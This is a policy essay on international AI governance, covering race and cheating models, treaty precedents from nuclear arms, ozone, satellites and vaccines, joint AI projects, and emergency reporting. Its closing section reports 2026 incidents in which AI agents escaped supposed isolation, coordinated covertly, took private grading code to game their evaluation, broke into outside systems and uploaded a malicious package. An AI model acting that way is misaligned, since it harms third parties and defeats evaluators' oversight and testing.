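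Roussel and colleagues think the game between states can change. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm from losing control at C. Even a state certain to win the race could expect only 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. Both states race when C is low and they are close rivals, and both pause without needing a treaty when C is very high. In between, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake it.

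Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls. These are weak evidence of how governments perceive the cost, which is what matters in the model.

A government may also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each. Over a whole race, safe developers can expect 59 each, while unsafe ones can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual racing therefore becomes the worse outcome once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. Nobody knows the real risk for AI, so two governments with different estimates could disagree about whether mutual racing is better than mutual restraint.

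### When cheating pays

Once a state has joined an agreement, it can still cheat. Let g be what it gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if other states detect it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)g > pL

which is the same as saying that p is below g ÷ (g + L). With g = 10 and L = 30, inspectors need at least a 25 percent chance of detecting a violation to make cheating unprofitable. If progress in AI makes a secret project worth 90, they need 75 percent. Members could instead keep the 25 percent and raise the penalty to 270, if they have a penalty that large. Better algorithms make matters worse on both sides of the formula, because they let a state do more with a smaller and less visible data center.

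The model assumes detection comes in time to cancel the gain. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a "breakout time" of about a year, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb after deciding to. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could conceivably be hours or even minutes, though the most dangerous work might take months. A state that finishes before anyone can respond keeps the gain and may also be too strong to punish.

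The model also assumes that other states always punish a violation they detect. If they punish only one in three, the expected penalty in the first example falls from 30 to 10, and the required chance of detection doubles to 50 percent.

This account also omits fear. A state may cheat because it suspects its rival of cheating, so false alarms can destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. In the assurance game above, racing against a restrained rival lowers a state's payoff from 10 to 2, so g is negative and no threat is needed. The purpose of inspections would be to reassure each side that the other was not racing.

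Inspections can make even honest states less secure. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a country's security. The problem is worst for technologies that armies and businesses both use heavily and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from ordinary AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, since the leading companies sell general-purpose models and use similar ones to speed up their own research.

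### Trade and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of a treaty that made staying out expensive. From 1990 its members could not import chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it controlled, from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to non-members either. They later stopped importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the treaty's limits. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their markets and suppliers. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

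It is hard to say how much of this was due to trade, because chemical companies had also developed substitutes and, from 1991, a fund paid many of developing countries' costs. Punishment alone would have done little for governments that wanted to comply but couldn't. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss its deadline for ending CFC production. Members restricted its exports, but donors also paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

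The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the members decided that such a ban was not feasible. Software written with the help of AI raises the same difficulty, so the protocol is a better precedent for trade in chips than for trade in such software.

### Iran and Syria

Sanctions deter cheating only if a state that complies can expect to avoid them. The IAEA can report violations but has no power to punish them, so after its inspectors investigated Iran's secret nuclear work in the early 2000s, its governing board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the sanctions led to negotiations and then to the nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its program and accepted extensive inspections in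 return for sanctions relief. In 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Brundage points out that hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main findings. But the United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder to verify than how much uranium it has enriched. Brundage also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. In September 2026 there was still no peace deal, and Trump told the UN that he could annihilate Iran without one, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026).

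Syria shows how a powerful ally can block punishment. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN team identifying those responsible. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, then authorized it to assign blame itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil reports that stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria.

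China and the United States also have vetoes in the Security Council, so it could not punish either of them for breaking an AI treaty. The most credible penalty would be for the other to stop complying too. In the assurance game, that would cut each country's payoff from 10 to 1, which is a strong deterrent if they believe those are the payoffs.

A state can also leave openly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put a country's supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state that left an AI treaty and kept the compute it had built up under it could immediately start racing to develop AI.

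### Export controls

A few countries dominate the supply of AI chips, so they can withhold chips from states that refuse to join an agreement or that break it. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips and the equipment for making them. So far, governments have used such controls mainly to compete. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China just before Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

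An export control encourages restraint only if the country under it can get it lifted by showing restraint. Otherwise the sensible response is to find other suppliers. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If the companies succeed, the United States will lose this leverage.

Governments can also control models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system, even though the executive order disclaimed one. The department showed that it could quickly take a hosted model off the market, but the company was American and the department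 was not enforcing an international agreement. Foreign customers who worry about losing access without warning may also turn to open-weight models.

### Benefits and sanctions

States can reward restraint with access to technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, or with access to markets, as a certification scheme might. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such rewards work only while members control something that others cannot easily get elsewhere.

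The United States and China are competing to supply other countries with AI, and neither has made safety its main condition. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, offered developing countries American AI systems, loans and volunteer technical experts in a speech in New Delhi, without asking for safety rules in return (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Schoemaker argues that a US-led supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, makes access to chips and compute conditional on political alignment, while China presents its offer to poorer countries as more inclusive. A government that dislikes one supplier's safety conditions could go to the other.

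Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions and visa bans for states that would not join for the benefits alone. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring in almost every other state. That seems plausible for a small country that needs foreign chips. Sanctions against the United States or China would be far more expensive for the countries imposing them, and the two would have to agree with each other before they could lead a coalition.

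### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and eventually bomb data centers. If each side expects this, neither should try to dominate. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

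Katzke and Futerman cite nearly the same behavior as a reason to fear a race. A state might gamble that it could keep an attack limited and then face stronger retaliation than it expected. Deterrence also requires each side to know when the other has gone too far. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a dangerous advance in AI could be an algorithm that a company developed on its ordinary servers. A state that misjudged such an advance could start a war over a harmless project or attack too late to stop a dangerous one.

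Iran's experience suggests that sabotage can delay a program without ending it. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and built more. After the 2025 bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so outsiders knew less about its nuclear material. Copies of AI models and algorithms would be harder to destroy than centrifuges. Scher and colleagues would also let members disrupt dangerous projects, but to enforce agreed limits, so a state would at least know in advance what might provoke an attack.

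### The American and Chinese positions

The US government opposes international control of AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, arguing that AI governance must be local and that a focus on speculative risks holds back competition and development. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI and refused to stifle a technology he expected to be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The administration also planned to press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

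Taken at face value, these statements describe a Deadlock. A government that expects enormous benefits from rapid development, and considers the risks speculative, would not want a mutual pause even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. Better verification would do little to bring the United States into a treaty unless its leaders also changed their minds about the danger.

China's government supports international governance in principle. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, an objection plainly aimed at American export controls. According to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and equal emphasis on development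 and security at the Security Council in September 2026.

China's 2023 initiative contains no proposal to limit AI training and no offer to admit inspectors. China risks little by supporting a strong institution while the United States refuses to join one, so China's statements are weak evidence of what it would accept in a negotiation.

The two governments may have more in common on narrower dangers. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). In September 2025 Trump promised an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that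 countries begin with rules they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing gains anything when terrorists can make such weapons, so g is small for safeguards against that danger, and even modest inspections and penalties might be enough.

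## Building AI jointly and sharing access to it

Some states might accept limits on AI in return for a share in it. Governments could build AI together and divide the results, or give other countries access to systems that companies have already built. People often call joint projects "a CERN for AI", but they use the name for projects with three different aims.

One aim of building AI jointly is safety research. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would try to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Another aim is to build frontier models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States build them with its allies and the leading Western companies. The most ambitious aim is a monopoly, in which members build the most powerful AI together and ban frontier training everywhere else. Forethought's *What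 an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, sketches such a project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

| | AI Safety Project | Allied partnership | AGI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Probably the governments, companies and civil society groups that lead it | The United States, its allies, companies and investors | Members, in proportion to their shares |
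| Who holds the model weights | AI companies, which grant access by agreement | The partnership, and perhaps licensed bodies in member countries | The founding members, each with part of an encrypted copy |
| Who may use the results | Everyone for safety findings; members might own or license other inventions | Users in member countries, with the United States first | Members, plus limited access for other countries that stop frontier training |
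| How secrecy works | Staff see only the models and information they need | US security agencies protect the sites and vet the staff | Two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights |

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford on its own the accelerators that particle physicists needed. It now has 25 members, which together contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to national income. Its convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. The Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, cost more than 4 billion francs, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN also counts the birth of the Web among its achievements.

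CERN's members built their accelerators one after another, so they could see how one machine performed before paying for a bigger one. Belfield proposes the same approach for AI, with a decision every year or two on whether to buy the next computing cluster. CERN's openness would be harder to copy. CERN can publish everything because its discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, can't be sold or used as weapons. Even so, it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

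Safety research is the closest match to CERN's work, since most of its findings are more useful if every developer has them. But safety researchers may need models that belong to companies, whereas CERN owns the machines its physicists use. Ho and colleagues point out that some work, such as designing tests, needs only the access that customers have. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. Open-weight models have made this easier since 2023, because researchers can now study systems only months behind the leading ones without asking permission. They still can't study the stronger models that companies keep for internal use, which may be the ones that most need studying.

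Ho and colleagues suggest letting safety researchers work for a company and the project at the same time, so that the project doesn't drain companies of these researchers. Another objection, which LawAI attributes to Kaushik and Korda, is that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what the goal is. This is a good argument against a crash program with one plan, but a weaker one against a shared laboratory, which could run competing experiments, as CERN does.

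### The Baruch Plan

The best-known attempt at an international monopoly on a dangerous technology came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the UN, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect less dangerous nuclear activities.

The reasoning came from a State Department report earlier that year. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police national programs that had lawful reasons to handle bomb material. If the authority alone were allowed to run enrichment plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The same logic makes a monopoly attractive for AI, because inspectors who found a large training run outside the joint project would not need to work out what the model could do to establish a violation.

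The plan failed for several connected reasons. Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto in a body where the United States had more friends. The two countries also disagreed about timing. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy them first. Neither trusted the other to carry out the second half of the bargain. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations, and the Soviet Union was already developing its own. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it with its veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

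Stalin might have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb. But the dispute about timing would return in any negotiation over an AI monopoly, because either the leading country would have to hand over its models or the others would have to stop trying to catch up before either side knew whether the project worked. LawAI describes two such proposals. Daniel Dewey suggested a joint project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, and admitted that it might be politically impossible. Andrea Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility and share breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. It would be accompanied by a global moratorium on training above a compute threshold.

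### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. The United States had the technology to build a network alone, but it wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements founding Intelsat.

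Intelsat's members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In return they got satellite links, a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system, and the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, although important decisions needed some support from its allies. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

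The project also changed which satellite technology was adopted. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had been planning satellites in lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries. The US government pushed Intelsat toward satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which poorer countries could use with simpler equipment. A joint AI project might likewise favor safer or more widely useful systems that companies have little reason to build.

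The United States had got its favorable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Membership eventually passed 100 countries. Intelsat faced competition from national satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. This forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat had to charge the same prices everywhere, poorer countries paid less too. Rich countries lost interest in this arrangement, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

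Intelsat shows that a government with a clear lead in a commercially and strategically important technology may share it if sharing serves its own aims. AI differs in two ways that weaken the comparison. Armed forces had separate satellites for secret communications, whereas the same general-purpose model can do both military and civilian work. The US government had also developed much of the satellite technology and controlled all the American rockets, while private companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips.

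### An American-led partnership

Belfield thinks the name "CERN for AI" is misleading for a frontier AI project, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. He prefers to compare such a project to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and a group of allies. Partners that pay more get more of the technology and receive their aircraft earlier. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

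The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a first model. People in member countries could then use the model through a hosted service. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure no licensee copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

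Under Belfield's plan, if the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Private developers could join, build on its models or train smaller models of their own. The joint project could thus gradually become a near-monopoly without any law against private training.

Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions in a joint project that its allies help pay for. It would consult them without giving them a formal vote, so their main power would be to withdraw. Withdrawal could hurt the United States, because it relies on Dutch equipment and Taiwanese chips, but allies that need American military protection might not dare to leave. Allies might also remember that Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

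Strict secrecy would make it harder to use the allies' talent. To resist theft by a foreign state, the project might require security clearances, ban personal phones and make people work in windowless rooms. Some secure facilities hire only citizens. These rules would slow research and put off many of the people the project is meant to attract. They are also imperfect, since Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

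### Cost beside private spending

The main economic argument for a joint project is that frontier AI will become too expensive for anyone else. In 2024 Belfield expected that the leading training runs of about 2030 might need hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company would have to bet its future on one. Companies have proved willing to spend such sums. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, analysts expect capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. Sharing costs is therefore a weaker reason for the United States to include its allies than it seemed two years ago.

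Countries without such companies have a stronger reason to pool money. On 2 December 2026 European governments launched EFAI, a joint laboratory that Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI research. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a nonprofit backed by seven countries, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

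EFAI's initial funding is less than the five American companies will together spend in an average day this year, which is about $1.9 billion. It is also far below what some European advocates thought necessary. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a competitive project would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips, on at most five campuses. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) describes an earlier and smaller effort, a contest the EU announced in February 2026 that would give one winner public computing time to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters.

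Supporters reply that clever design can replace some of the money. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to the frontier at much lower cost. It adds that the EU's existing and planned AI computing centers represent more than €20 billion, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers "originate from or work in" countries other than the United States and China. But those 87 include people who have left for American companies, whom a joint laboratory would have to persuade to return. Leicht's *The Moonshot* is more pessimistic and notes that even companies near the frontier are struggling. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

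A project with EFAI's budget is unlikely to overtake the leading companies, but it could still be useful. European governments once pooled money to build Airbus as a competitor to Boeing, and an essay in the Gulf Times calls for an "Airbus for AI" that would train open base models for anyone to use. Brookings suggests that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where reliability and legal control matter more than cost. For example, a hospital that cannot risk losing access to a foreign service might accept a slightly weaker model that it can run itself.

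### Power and rivals

Whether a joint project would concentrate power depends on what would happen without it. Forethought expects an international project to be less likely to lead to an AI-enabled dictatorship than one run by the US government alone, because other governments would insist on checks. But it would put more power in one place than several regulated companies would. Belfield estimates that the partnership might cut the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He ranks it ahead of both private and purely American projects on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and a poorly run partnership could easily do worse.

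Forethought's 2026 plan proposes building the checks into the hardware. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and half of the data centers. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Every founder's leaders could switch off the data centers, and no founder could decrypt the weights alone. The plan calls for this encryption only if it is technically possible. Encrypting stored weights may be easier than protecting a model while it runs, because it has to be usable then. The safeguards would also have to stop Americans from copying the running model inside data centers on American soil.

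Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10 percent reserve of shares. Half of the reserve would be split equally among these countries and half by population. If the project were worth $1 trillion and 190 countries qualified, each would get shares worth about $263 million from the equal half. A country with 2 percent of their combined population would get another $1 billion. Countries that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade with members.

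China could join, but not as a founder, and it might see the offer much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's. Belfield argues that China would fear an allied project less than a secret American one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to take part in a surprise attack. That may be true, but his plan would also continue to deny China the best chips. Intersputnik, the Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat, began in 1971 and stayed small. A rival Chinese AI project would be much more serious, because Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones.

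The larger budget could speed up the race. Forethought suggests training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down when it needs to. This works only if the members do slow down and their rivals don't respond by spending more.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments can also share a technology without building it together. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that have the technology promise to help others use it. The IAEA provides much of this help, with a fund of roughly €90 million a year for projects in around 150 countries. The agency trains staff for cancer clinics, for example, and helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly by releasing sterilized males.

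Most treaty members have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, though security guarantees and fear of sanctions probably mattered more than technical help. Shared technology has also been misused. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by agreeing on common export rules.

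The IAEA's fuel bank is a more careful way to share. A country that enriches its own uranium for power stations can use the same equipment to make bomb material. Many governments would buy fuel instead if they were sure that nobody would cut them off for political reasons. Donors therefore gave about $150 million for a reserve in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel one large reactor. A country that complies with IAEA safeguards can buy from the reserve at market prices if its normal supply fails. No country is known to have needed it. That is consistent with the reserve working as insurance, but it does not show that the reserve has stopped anyone from building an enrichment plant, and Iran continued to enrich its own uranium.

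An AI version of a uranium reserve could keep hosted models running for countries that lose their supplier. The US order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 shows why a government might want this. But uranium stays useful for decades, while chips and models go out of date within a few years, so an AI reserve would need constant funding and the cooperation of the companies whose services it was meant to back up.

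Directly exchanging access to AI for restraint in developing it works best with countries that have little chance of catching up. LawAI summarizes an argument by Stafford and Trager that a leader and a distant follower can both gain from such a deal. The follower gets technology it could not have built, and the leader faces one fewer competitor. Most countries are distant followers in frontier AI, but China is not, and it would give up much more by stopping its own development.

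### Vaccines

Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies, UN agencies and foundations, has made vaccines much cheaper for poor countries since 2000. It combines orders from dozens of these countries, so manufacturers can plan for large sales at low prices. The price of its five-in-one childhood vaccine fell from more than $3 a dose to less than $1. By Gavi's own count, it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children and prevented more than 18 million deaths.

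Where no suitable product exists, Gavi can create a market for one. Donors promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of a new pneumonia vaccine if companies made it and agreed to a long-term price ceiling. Governments could do the same for AI that companies have little reason to build. Donors might pay for each use of a medical translation system in Tigrinya, but only after independent tests showed that it no longer made errors such as translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

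Pooled buying worked less well in an emergency. COVAX, which Gavi helped run, aimed to deliver two billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, restricted exports during its own outbreak. AI chips could become scarce in the same way, and governments would probably serve their own companies and armed forces first. Gavi also depends on donors. In 2025 it raised just over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for the next five years, after the United States said it would stop contributing.

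### Money for AI capacity

No AI initiative is on Gavi's scale. In 2023 Britain, Canada and other donors announced an £80 million program for AI in international development, mainly in Africa. Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, began in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. A year later the UN Secretary-General called for a global fund of $3 billion, less than the five American companies spend in two days.

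These figures are donors' commitments and targets, not the amount of help that has arrived. Computing time is easier to count, but the schemes that offer it are small. ICAIN, a Swiss-led network, began with pilot projects that give African researchers time on European supercomputers.

More money would solve only part of the problem. Ho and colleagues doubt that a new body to expand access to AI would help poor countries more than ordinary development programs would, because lack of access is only one of the obstacles.

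### The limits set by dual use

The same capable general-purpose AI model can help a student write software and help a criminal break into a bank, whereas a childhood vaccine is useless as a weapon and low-enriched uranium needs much more processing before it can be used in one. Suppliers can limit the risk of misuse by choosing what to share, but safer forms of sharing usually leave the recipient more dependent on the supplier.

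| What a country receives | Can the supplier take it back? | Main danger | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow tool, such as eye screening | Yes, if the supplier hosts it | Mistakes more than misuse | Local staff and services |
| Hosted access to a general model | Yes, immediately | Users evade the safeguards or train a copy on the answers | The supplier's permission |
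| Computing time | Yes, by ending access | Users train or run a dangerous model | The data center's owner |
| Chips | Not easily | The owner resells them or uses them in secret | Electricity, spare parts and newer chips |
| Model weights | No | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards | Enough chips to run the model |

Ho and colleagues suggest that a body sharing frontier AI might exclude states likely to use it for war. Such conditions are easiest to enforce when the supplier hosts the model, because it can watch for misuse and close accounts. They are much harder to enforce when the model's weights are shared, because one careless or dishonest licensee could release them irreversibly.

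Open-weight models reduce both the risk and the value of sharing hosted access. If a country can already download a model with similar abilities, giving it hosted access to another adds little danger, but also gives it little reason to accept limits. Governments are most likely to change their behavior in return for access to the newest and most capable systems, which suppliers have the strongest reasons to withhold.

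## Warning other countries and responding to emergencies

To warn each other about AI failures in time, countries would need to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, who must report it, how quickly and to whom, who judges how serious it is, and who may act. Governments have written such rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but have not published rules for using it.

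### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later a radiation alarm went off at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station because a worker had fallout on his shoes. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television reported the accident that evening.

IAEA members adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Under the notification convention, a state must report an accident if radioactive material could cross a border and affect safety in another country. It must tell the affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and then send details that help them protect people, such as the likely path of the release. Each state names a contact point available day and night. The convention sets no radiation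 threshold for reporting and does not define "forthwith" in hours, so the country that had the accident decides both.

Under the assistance convention, a country can ask other members or the IAEA for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere. Members that are asked must promptly say whether they can help, but they may refuse. The country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory.

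Governments could agree so quickly partly because the conventions require little of them. Neither provides for inspections or penalties. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, at levels too low to harm anyone there. No country reported an accident. Scientists traced the release to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied it.

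### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement under the World Health Organization (WHO), are more exact. The old version covered only a few named diseases, so China had no duty under it to report the new disease SARS in 2002. WHO members rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any dangerous event. A government now asks four questions about an outbreak:

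- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, so it can take three days to notify WHO without breaking the rules. WHO can also follow up on news stories and other unofficial reports, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The declaration comes with recommendations, which countries may ignore.

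WHO learned of Covid-19 before the Chinese government notified it. On 31 December 2019, its staff in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for replying. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when 18 other countries already had cases. An independent panel that WHO set up at its members' request later concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. Faster reporting would have helped, but even after the warning many governments waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month.

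WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The amendments took effect in September 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 emergency began. The United States rejected them. WHO still cannot enter a country without permission or punish a government for reporting late.

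### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored their evaluation. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

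Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris, and developers around the world download models from it. An intruder who altered a popular model could therefore reach users in dozens of countries. But no treaty required the US government to warn other governments. The public learned the details from OpenAI, METR and the press.

Other companies then reported similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers in any country could have downloaded it. British government testers reported a separate incident with a Claude model. CNN reported in August that a Meta model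 had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the break-ins.

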